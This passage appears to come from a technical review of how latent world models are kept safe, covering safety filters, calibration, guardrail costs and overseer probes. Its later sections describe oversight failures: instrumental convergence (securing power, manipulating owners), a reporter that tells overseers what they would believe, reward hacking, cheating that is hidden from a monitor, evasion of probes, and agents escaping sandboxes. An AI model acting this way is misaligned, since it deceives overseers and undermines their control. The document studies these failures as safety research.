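The procedure for a failed plan begins when someone notices the failure. But a system can also do something dangerous while completing its task, and a success rate won't show that.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a mug from the counter to the table. In one recording a person has just filled the mug with boiling water, and in another the mug stays empty. The reward depends only on where the mug ends up, so a model can predict it from an embedding that records only the mug's position. But that embedding leaves out the boiling water, which the robot needs to know about to decide whether it can safely swing the mug past a child.

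Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, call this the difference between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency. Let $h$ be everything the system has observed, $z$ its embedding, $a$ an action, $r$ the reward and $c$ a cost that measures harm. One way to write the two requirements is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid z,a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a] \quad\text{(task)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c\mid z,a]=\mathbb{E}[c\mid h,a] \quad\text{(safety)}.$$

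An embedding that records only the mug's position meets the task requirement but not the safety requirement. An encoder can lose the mug's contents for many reasons, including the preference for slow features that made earlier models record a fixed background and ignore a moving dot. If somebody filled the mug before the camera was on, $h$ doesn't contain the hazard either, so the robot may scald someone even when the embedding fully meets the safety requirement.

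### How a latent safety filter works

Developers often try to prevent such harm with a latent safety filter, which checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes the basic design. Developers label recorded observations as safe or unsafe and train a classifier $\ell$ on the observations' embeddings, so that $\ell(z)<0$ marks an embedding $z$ as a failure.

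Recognising a failure isn't enough, because by then it has happened. The filter therefore also learns a value for each action:

$$Q(z,a)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next embedding. $Q$ is the smallest safety margin the system will meet if it takes action $a$ now and the safest available actions afterwards. A car one metre from a wall has not yet failed, but if it is moving too fast to stop, $Q$ is negative for every action. When $Q$ for the proposed action falls below a threshold, the filter substitutes the action with the highest $Q$. A simpler version predicts the results of the planned actions and switches to a prepared fallback, such as holding still, if any predicted embedding looks too dangerous.

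Both versions depend on the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the model can make false predictions about the future in situations its training data didn't cover. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), such errors can make a filter overcautious or, worse, overconfident in unsafe regions.

### A temperature the camera can't see

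*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests filters on a real robot arm and identifies two ways they can fail. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is violating a safety limit now. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations aren't enough to predict it.

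To test the estimation gap, the researchers had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the wax not to exceed 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images together. Both were versions of Dreamer, which learns by reconstructing its observations and so is not a JEPA. The infrared images also supplied the safety labels. In each trial the arm kept the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift the pan to keep the wax within the limit. The filter did so in all 20 trials with the model trained on both kinds of image, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour-only model.

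To measure the gap, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the safety label $Y$ from the embedding of an observation $X$. The probe's average error in bits or nats puts a lower limit on the information that the observation carries about safety:

$$I(Y;X)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q_{\text{probe}}(Y\mid X)\big],$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives a score between 0 and 1. Colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. Plain accuracy hid most of this difference, at 87% and 97%. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe frames equal weight, was 63% for colour, not far above guessing. The wax scores come from only about four held-out recordings, and a linear probe may miss information, but the infrared result shows that the labels and the method worked.

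The researchers also had each model predict 16 steps ahead. Both missed about a fifth of the real failures. In 15% of all cases, the colour model also predicted a failure that didn't happen, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one example it predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating. If a model predicts overheating whether or not the arm lifts the pan, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift it.

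In a simulated version, a vehicle started on a hot plate and had to leave before it overheated, but the colour images showed the damage only after it had left. The filter trained on those images stopped the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without looking burnt. An overseer relying on the same camera would have missed the failure.

#### Extra sensors during training

Kim and colleagues then trained a third wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. This training can't add information to a colour image, and the information score stayed low, at 0.15. Yet the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It lifted earlier than the filter with both cameras, and at much more varied temperatures. Probably the model had learned that lifting cools the wax but still couldn't judge how hot the wax was.

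These trials are better evidence than the accompanying prediction score, an F1 that rose from 0.899 to 0.943. That score measures how well the model detects "safe" outcomes, and about 90% of outcomes were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have scored about 0.95.

Both the diagnosis and the repair work only for a hazard that somebody has thought of and can measure. The diagnosis, for example, relied on labels from the infrared camera. Engineers who choose a system's variables by hand know when it doesn't measure temperature, but a latent world model learns its own variables, and nothing in it indicates that temperature is missing.

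### A spill that nobody can foresee

To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The world model followed DINO-WM's design and predicted embeddings from a frozen image encoder. A second version also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Colour images revealed a spill almost perfectly once it had happened, with an information score of 0.96, but before a spill, a full bottle looked the same as an empty one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one.

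The problem barely showed in the offline test on recorded sequences, where the F1 scores were 0.988 for the model with colour alone and 0.991 for the model with touch. The difference was clear only when the two models disagreed, and in those cases the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. An overseer with only one model can't make this comparison.

Kim and colleagues left the model alone and changed the threshold for stepping in, using a method called conformal calibration. They collected 50 spills and set the threshold $\epsilon$ so that

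$$\Pr\Big[\max_k p_{\text{fail}}(z_k)<\epsilon \;\Big|\; \text{the actions cause a spill}\Big]\le 0.12 ,$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}(z_k)$ is the predicted probability of a spill at step $k$. The guarantee holds if future spills are exchangeable with the 50 collected ones, roughly as if all came at random from the same pool. The threshold came out at 0.02 for colour alone and 0.24 with touch. The researchers then ran each system 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

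| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration brought both systems close to the target. But the colour-only system got close by stopping the arm in 82% of empty-bottle trials, because it couldn't distinguish harmless bottles from the others.

#### Calibrated probabilities

An overseer may want a trustworthy probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) used camera images to forecast whether a vehicle would still be on its track, or a balanced pole still upright, many frames later. Their forecasts are calibrated if about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of being safe turn out safe. They corrected the raw probabilities using held-out data, then used conformal calibration to put an interval around each one.

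For one of the latent world models on a simulated racing track, the average gap between forecast and actual frequency fell from 0.547 to 0.014 for forecasts 180 frames ahead. On the three tasks, the intervals contained the true calibration error 96% to 99% of the time, against a target of 95%. The guarantee applies to averages over groups of similar forecasts, not to each situation.

Calibration doesn't make distant dangers easier to predict. When the same racing model had to classify situations as safe or unsafe, it called 17% of unsafe situations safe when predicting 60 frames ahead and 36% when predicting 180 frames ahead. A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If half of all bottles are full and only the full ones spill, a model that always predicts a 50% chance of a spill is calibrated but can't tell which bottles will spill. Mao and colleagues limit their method to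 systems whose safety is visible in the sensor data, so it doesn't cover hidden dangers such as stress inside an aircraft's structure.

### What the encoder drops, the filter can't restore

In the wax and rice experiments, the problem was the camera. A filter can also miss a hazard that is in plain view. If the encoder gives a dangerous scene and a safe one the same embedding, the filter can't tell them apart.

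*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a safety filter on a JEPA's embedding can fail to tell a dangerous action from a safe one. A planner pushed a simulated ball through a maze, with a block somewhere in the way in each episode. The encoder received camera images that showed the block, along with the ball's position and velocity. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter gave the same verdict for both scenes in every pair, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116.

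They compared this filter with two alternatives, calibrating all three to accept 2% of dangerous actions.

| Embedding that the filter reads | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 0% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 10% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 86% |

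In the first row, the filter met its guarantee overall because the great majority of hazards were the maze's walls, which never move and which the filter can avoid by knowing where the ball is. But it accepted more than one in seven of the hazards that the block caused. An overseer who checked only the calibrated figure, which averages over all hazards, would have approved the filter.

Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. The planner reached 72% of its goals with the separate encoder's filter, the same as with no filter, and 39% with the filter on the world model's embedding. But it touched the walls in 6% of episodes with the separate encoder's filter, compared with 1% with the other filter. The study covers one maze, and the separate encoder had a different architecture and an extra training target (the time the ball needs to brake), so the comparison doesn't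 prove that separation alone caused the difference.

#### A remedy for one omission and not another

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the maze's world model to prevent a different omission. Suppose a machine's state consists of two numbers, $x_u$, which doubles at every step without correction, and $x_s$, which halves. An encoder that keeps only $x_s$ can predict its next embedding exactly, and if the recorded values of $x_s$ follow a bell curve, it can satisfy SIGReg too. Both parts of the loss are then at their minimum. But an $x_u$ of 0.001 grows past 1 in ten steps, and no controller that sees only the embedding can stop it. Toso and colleagues prove that this can happen in linear systems, and observed a similar failure in a simplified model of a pole balanced on a cart.

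The proposed remedy is an inverse-dynamics loss in which the model infers a whole sequence of actions instead of one. In the linear case, and with sufficiently varied actions, a model that does this perfectly must keep every direction that the actions can change over the length of the sequence. The actions don't change the block in the maze, so the loss doesn't require the model to keep it. That is probably why the encoder dropped it, although nobody has tested this explanation.

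#### An omission that leaves no trace

Monitoring the system while it runs may not help. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with an example much like the two-number machine. Two runs have the same setup, except that $x_u$ starts at $0$ in one and $0.001$ in the other. Both produce the same embeddings and actions, and every prediction is exact, so surprise is zero. But one run is heading for disaster, and no monitor that reads only embeddings and actions can tell which.

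The result depends on a hidden variable that grows without limit and makes the system ever less safe. If the hidden variable dies away on its own, a filter's guarantee can survive with a margin. Let $s(x)$ be the true safety of the physical state $x$, and $\phi(z)$ the filter's estimate, which must not overstate the safety of one chosen reference state for each embedding. Then

$$s(x)\ \ge\ \phi(z)-D(z),$$

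where $D(z)$ is the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference among reachable states with embedding $z$. A further margin covers errors in the predictor. The difficulty is that calculating $D(z)$ requires the physical states, which the encoder was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Checking physical limits outside latent space

One response is to predict in latent space but check safety in metres and degrees. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *JEPA-Shield* on simulated parking, using LeWM to predict from overhead images. Their baseline added a probe to estimate the clearance to obstacles along each predicted future, and penalised plans that came too close. Even so, 36.5% of attempts with a car were unsafe, as were 41.7% with a tractor and trailer and 12.5% with a car in a photorealistic car park.

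The full system works in four steps:

1. One network converts LeWM's predicted embeddings into physical movement, and another draws a map of unsafe areas from the current image.
2. Conformal calibration on 1,000 recordings shows how far the predicted movement can be wrong, with a target of covering the whole path 95% of the time.
3. The system widens the predicted path by that amount.
4. It keeps only the part of a plan from which the vehicle can still stop without the widened path breaking a limit.

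This system had no unsafe episodes in 288 attempts and parked successfully in 82% to 99% of them, depending on the setting. Without the widening, some unsafe episodes returned. Zero in 288 is strong evidence of improvement, but the true average rate of unsafe episodes could still be as high as about 1%.

The guarantee covers errors in the predicted movement, not in the map, and the map comes from the same frozen encoder. If the encoder had dropped an obstacle, the map would have lacked it too. A shield with its own sensor avoids that dependence, but that sensor can also miss obstacles. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), which combines a JEPA with such a shield, gives the example of a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses. It adds that "the JEPA contributes no guarantee whatsoever".

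### What assurance engineers ask for

Engineers who approve safety-critical systems want more than a good score. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, an article from the University of York's centre for the safety of autonomous systems, Zou (2026) describes assurance as justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended setting. Engineers build that confidence through analysis, testing, monitoring and a structured safety argument, from the first requirements to daily operation. Zou argues that world models usually leave out much of what the safety argument needs, including its assumptions, the limits of uncertainty, cause and effect, and the conditions under which the system may operate.

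The maze filter's 2% guarantee doesn't extend to a planner's actions, because the filter was calibrated on random pushes and a planner chooses its pushes deliberately. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave that extension to future work.

Zou illustrates cause and effect with visibility. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer also needs to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse during a journey, and whether the car can detect that it has left the conditions it was tested in.

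The training data need scrutiny too, because deliberately corrupted data can leave a model's ordinary test scores intact.

Wang and colleagues sort evidence by how far it reaches, from the model's predictions to the choice of plans, the resulting behaviour and finally sustained operation. The information score for wax is evidence about the model, and the lifted pan is evidence about behaviour. None of the experiments described here tested a filter through months of use, software updates and failing sensors. Wang and colleagues also want every safety claim to state its conditions, the version of the model, the measure used and the furthest consequence anyone has demonstrated. For the filter on the maze model's own embedding, such a claim would be that one trained version, in one simulated maze and under random pushes, accepted about 2% of all hazards and 15% of those caused by the block.

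## What do the checks leave open about a system whose goals are set in latent space?

LeCun wants to build safety limits into a planner's objective so that it never chooses a plan that breaks them, instead of using a filter to block actions it has already proposed. An overseer could read part of such a system's goals directly from the code, but the rest of the goals would still depend on what the embeddings mean.

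### An agent that minimises costs

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a whole agent in which the JEPA is one part. A perception module estimates the state of the world. An actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module gives each state a score. The score, called the energy, is a single number that LeCun compares to discomfort:

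$$E(s)=\mathrm{IC}(s)+\mathrm{TC}(s).$$

The intrinsic cost, $\mathrm{IC}$, measures what is bad now, such as being close to a fire or running low on energy. Programmers write it, and training never changes it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour. The trainable critic, $\mathrm{TC}$, estimates how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. It learns from stored pairs of past states and the costs that followed them, in the simplest case by reducing

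$$\big(\mathrm{TC}(s_t)-\mathrm{IC}(s_{t+\delta})\big)^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is a delay. A robot at the top of a staircase has suffered no damage yet, but a critic trained on earlier falls would give that position a high cost.

The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted energy, carries out the first action and plans again. LeWM's planner works in much the same way, but its only cost is the distance to a goal image, with no intrinsic cost or critic.

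LeCun's argument for safety starts from a weakness of language models. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he says that fine-tuning can cover common questions but always leaves a long tail of others. He was talking about nonsensical answers, but he applies similar reasoning to safety. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that users can jailbreak language models and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them fully, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). A system driven by objectives could check safety constraints before it acts. One way to write such a planner is

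$$a^*=\arg\min_a \sum_t\Big[C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_t)+\sum_i\lambda_i G_i(\hat s_t)\Big],$$

where $\hat s_t$ is a predicted state, $C_{\text{task}}$ depends on what the user wants, and each $G_i$ is a fixed guardrail cost with weight $\lambda_i$. A cunning request can change the task cost, but the guardrails stay as they were. LeCun calls for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning", in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the task to making aeroplanes safe.

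This has some merit, since a guardrail cost has a known location and a developer can compute it for thousands of test states without running the robot. But the critic and the world model are trained networks, so they also fail on some rare inputs. The contrast with language models is also less sharp than it sounds. At the same event in Seoul, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

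A weighted sum also lets the planner trade safety for progress. If reaching past a child adds 10 to the guardrail cost and takes 12 off the task cost, the planner will do it. A hard limit would rule that out, provided the world model predicts the child's position correctly.

The parking experiments with JEPA-Shield come closest to testing the idea. Their baseline used a probe to penalize coming too close to obstacles, which is effectively a guardrail cost, yet more than a third of its attempts with a car were unsafe. A better probe might have lowered that share, but the result shows that adding the right term to the objective isn't enough.

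### Costs that nobody knows how to write

LeCun blames poor containment for recent incidents with language-model agents, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes had failed to contain them. A planner that minimises an objective function also does what its developers asked, so whether it behaves well depends largely on whether they asked for the right thing.

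In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows how to write that cost. LeCun's paper lists possible ingredients in a few phrases, without code or an argument that the resulting agent would be controllable.

Some of the ingredients would make the agent harder to control. Suppose a low battery counts as hunger, and the agent is capable enough to foresee that people might not recharge it. It can then make future hunger less likely by securing its own power supply, perhaps by sweet-talking its owners or moving somewhere it can recharge without permission. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to keep running, gather resources and stop others from changing its goals. Byrnes argues that removing hunger from the list wouldn't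 help much, because wanting to design a better solar cell leads to the same behaviour.

Other ingredients are meant to make the agent kind, such as a low cost when it perceives joy in nearby humans. Byrnes guesses at how a developer might build this:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain.
2. A network learns to predict their ratings.
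3. The developer freezes the network and puts it into the intrinsic cost.

A robot that strapped people to beds and gave them heroin until they praised it would then score very well. Byrnes uses this example to illustrate how the score can go wrong, not as a forecast. The rating network and the critic both have to score situations unlike any in their training data, while the planner searches for whatever they score highest. This is the optimizer's curse applied to goals. The planner doesn't need much intelligence for this to happen, since even CEM found overrated plans on Metaworld. A penalty for unusual plans might help, but Byrnes expects the obvious versions to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and invent.

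A reply under the post corrects it by pointing out that the intrinsic cost takes the world model's latent state as input, not the camera's pixels. LeCun's paper confirms this. Byrnes answers that using the latent state may ease the rating network's problem but makes the labels harder to supply, because a latent state may record how the system conceives of a scene, and people can't easily label that as good or bad. He also asks how a fixed cost can work with latents that keep changing.

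Another commenter proposes training separate networks to translate latent states into text, and updating the world model only rarely, perhaps every five years, so that people and safeguards can keep up. Updating so rarely would reduce the drift, but the agent could then learn very little on the job. A third suggests replacing visible joy with how properly informed people, free of manipulation, would judge the outcome. Byrnes agrees that such changes would improve the proposal, but says it still lacks a cost that gives a strong reason to expect a safe agent.

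LeCun said in Seoul that building in such safety checks is hard but still an engineering problem. Byrnes could accept that, since his complaint is that nobody has solved it yet. He thinks a solution probably exists because human brains sometimes produce kindness.

### A fixed cost on embeddings that move

Byrnes's question about changing latents has a precise answer, and it is bad news for fixed costs. Take an embedding of a frying pan with two coordinates. The first, $z_1$, is positive when the pan is hotter than a safe limit, and the second, $z_2$, is positive when the pan is red. The guardrail is

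$$G(z)=\max(0,z_1).$$

Suppose that further training swaps the encoder's two coordinates. The predictor swaps them too, so the prediction loss stays the same, as Zhang and colleagues' proof about changes of coordinates implies. SIGReg's penalty doesn't change either, and a newly fitted probe recovers heat as easily as before. But the guardrail's code still reads the same coordinate, so it now penalises pans for being red rather than hot.

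Byrnes quotes a passage in which LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be fixed so that behaviour can't drift. If the cost is computed from embeddings, fixing its code prevents drift only if the encoder is fixed too. Otherwise the developer has to refit the cost after every encoder update, and only the labels used to refit it stay fixed.

Rescaling the embeddings can also shift the balance between safety and the task. If all embeddings become ten times as large, the guardrail above has only a tenth of its former weight relative to a squared distance to the goal. SIGReg largely prevents such rescaling, but it does not prevent the swap.

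Freezing the encoder stops the drift, but neither a cost function nor a safety filter can recover a distinction that the encoder never made. Latent distance misled the planner in TwoRoom even though the encoder preserved the agent's position. A critic has a further problem, because it learns from observed states but has to score predicted ones. Singh's step-counting network for TwoRoom is such a critic, and it had this problem.

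An overseer can test a cost function by treating it as a probe with fixed weights. For the pan, this means computing $G$ on held-out frames with known temperatures, then on predictions of those frames, and repeating both tests after every update. An ordinary probe, retrained after each update, would learn new weights and hide the swap. The test requires measured temperatures, however, and for many of the things people care about, the only available measure is human judgment.

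### A readout that reports what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center describe how such judgments can go wrong in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a perfect photograph of it in front of the lens would look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

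The predictor may represent the theft internally, since it had to predict what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for cases they can judge. A direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, would fit those answers perfectly, but so would a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

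In a latent predictor, the reporter could be a linear probe. Let $d$ be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ be 1 if a viewer would believe it is there.

| Case | $d$ | $b$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stays locked | 1 | 1 | there | there |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | 0 | 0 | gone | gone |
| A thief leaves a photograph with visible edges | 0 | 0 | gone | gone |
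| A thief leaves a perfect photograph | 0 | 1 | gone | there |

Only the first three cases can have reliable human labels. Suppose the embedding records $d$ with strength $s_d$ and $b$ with strength $s_b$, in separate directions. The probe computes

$$\hat y=w_d s_d d+w_b s_b b ,$$

and because $d=b$ in every training case, any weights with $w_d s_d+w_b s_b=1$ give zero error. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, it finds the smallest ones that fit. In the fourth case, that probe's answer is

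$$\hat y=\frac{s_b^2}{s_d^2+s_b^2}.$$

If the embedding records the appearance and the fact equally strongly, the probe outputs 0.5. If it records the appearance three times as strongly, the probe outputs 0.9, which indicates with some confidence that the stolen diamond is there. An encoder trained on camera frames may well record appearances more strongly. A single perfect photograph with the wrong label in the training data would push the output even higher.

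Most of the usual checks can't tell the two reporters apart:

- The prediction loss and the effective rank describe the model and don't involve the reporter.
- Held-out accuracy is the same for both if the same viewers supply the labels.
- Control tasks and random-weights baselines show that a probe has found something real, but $d$ and $b$ are both real.
- A decoder draws a diamond, because that is what the camera will show.
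- Surprise stays low, because the photograph appears as predicted.

If testers remove the diamond themselves, or put a scale under it, they know the truth in the fourth case and can see which reporter gets it right. This covers only the tricks that testers can think of and carry out. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable planner might fool those too.

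An intervention could also help show whether the probe reads $d$ or $b$. The overseer edits the embedding along the direction the probe reads, then runs the predictor through actions that open the vault and remove the photograph. If the probe reads $d$, the edit should change whether the model predicts an empty pedestal. If it reads $b$, the edit should change only the predicted view before the photograph is removed. This would need a predictor that works on edited embeddings, and the overseer would have to recognise a predicted empty pedestal by comparing its embedding with those of real ones.

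Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state can fail to make them more honest. A reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, which makes its answers vary a great deal with the state.

Latent prediction adds a difficulty to the original puzzle. A model that predicts video has to represent whatever determines the video, but a JEPA's encoder may drop the difference between a diamond and a good photograph of one. If it does, no honest reporter can exist for that model. An overseer should therefore first use independent labels, such as readings from the scale, to check that the embedding contains $d$.

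The argument shows that a human simulator would fit the training data, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, but they find it plausible that translating the model's own understanding is the most natural way to answer.

### Would a world model use human concepts?

How hard it is to build honest readouts depends partly on how closely the model's concepts match ours. One reason to hope for a close match is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. It holds that the world largely determines which concepts are efficient, so different learners should arrive at the same ones. For example, almost any learner that has to predict a forest would find the concept of a tree useful.

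Some alignment researchers conclude that reading the world model would be enough to align the whole system. Many parts of an agent have to use the world model, so it should store information in a consistent format. Someone who decoded that format could find the concept of, say, a person's consent and define the agent's goals in terms of it. This would replace Byrnes's rating network with a concept the model already needs for its predictions.

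The plan makes several assumptions:

- **Presence.** The model must have had a use for the concept. Training on pushing blocks gives it no reason to represent consent.
- **Uniqueness.** A model may hold several overlapping versions of one concept, each of which matches the human one only roughly.
- **Format.** The knowledge must be in one place and in one code, not scattered among special-purpose shortcuts.
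- **Connection.** Finding a concept doesn't make an agent care about it. Somebody still has to build a cost on it that holds up under search.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives the hypothesis limited support. Zhang and colleagues' linear maps between separately trained models worked well for JEPAs trained on toy objects, but much less well for encoders trained on ImageNet. Such maps also measure only whether the models' representations match, and models could share a concept that no human has.

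Direct comparisons with human concepts are less encouraging. V-JEPA 2 spreads the direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, and Tjitrahardja could describe only some of the features selected from the model. The Othello models tend to merge boards that have the same legal moves, an abstraction that is efficient for the training task but that human players don't use. Simple physical variables such as position often appear in readable form, but nobody has shown the same for concepts like harm or consent, which a guardrail would need.

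### No written reasoning to read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model reading this text could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks, often because the reasoning model had written down its plan to cheat. LeWM's planner produces no text for an overseer to read when it chooses a plan.

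A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it gave an answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that changed their answers, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A planner has no such gap between its stated and actual reasons, because it picks plans by their scores, and a log can record every candidate's score and how much each term contributed to it.

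Suppose the log shows that the chosen plan scored 14 and the runner-up 15, and that the guardrail added nothing to either score. The overseer then knows for certain that the guardrail didn't affect the choice between them, but can't tell from the log whether there was no hazard or the embedding failed to record it. The numbers certainly drove the planner's decision, but their meaning is in doubt, whereas a language model's words are easy to understand but may not have driven its decision. Adding a language model to describe the plan would leave the meaning of the numbers in doubt and raise the further question of whether the description reflects what drove the decision. The description could owe more to the language model than to the embedding, just as a decoder's picture can owe more to the decoder.

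### Which worries need an agent

Some of these worries don't apply to a predictor used on its own, such as V-JEPA 2 when a company uses it only to label kitchen videos. It has no cost function to minimise and doesn't search through actions, so seeking power or tampering with a camera would serve no goal. A predictor could in theory contain a hidden planner, but Byrnes considers that unlikely in this kind of architecture and thinks developers could guard against it.

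Without an agent, the encoder can still leave out a hazard, and a probe trained on human labels can still learn the viewers' mistakes. But there is no search for the scenes where those mistakes are largest.

Adding even a simple planner changes that, as the overrated plans on Metaworld show. Instrumental convergence would take much more than a simple planner, because the world model would have to represent the system's own power supply and the people who control it, and the planner would have to look far enough ahead for those facts to matter. LeWM plans 25 actions ahead in a world that contains a block and a pusher. An overseer could probe a more capable system for such facts and test whether changing them changes the chosen plan.

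### Training against a probe

A developer who finds a worrying signal may be tempted to train it away. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ raises an alarm when $w^\top z$ is above zero, and the developer adds a penalty for alarms to the training loss. The smallest change that silences the alarm is

$$z' = z-\frac{w^\top z}{\|w\|^2}\,w ,$$

which removes what this probe reads and leaves everything else in the embedding alone. If the model also records the same fact in another direction, the predictor and the planner can go on using it. V-JEPA 2's code for the direction of motion has this kind of redundancy.

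This can happen without the model intending to hide anything. Gradient descent follows whichever change lowers the loss, so the problem affects bare predictors too. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions probes that a model learns to evade as one weakness of current measurements. Written reasoning has the same weakness. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

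Training flagged models until they pass a probe makes passing weaker evidence of safety. For example, if 100 of 1,000 trained models are dangerous, a probe might flag 90 of the dangerous ones and none of the others. If the developer discards the flagged models, 10 of the remaining 910 are dangerous, or 1.1%. If the developer instead trains the flagged models until the probe no longer flags them, and this repairs half of them and hides the problem in the rest, all 1,000 models pass, but 55 of them, or 5.5%, are dangerous.

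Training a model to make a variable readable is a different case. Zhu and colleagues wanted the embedding to change when they trained LeWM to report the balls' positions, and planning improved greatly. But the accuracy of the head that reports those positions no longer shows what latent prediction alone would have taught the model. In both cases, an overseer needs a measurement that was not used in training, such as a different kind of probe fitted afterwards on new data, or a test of what the system does.
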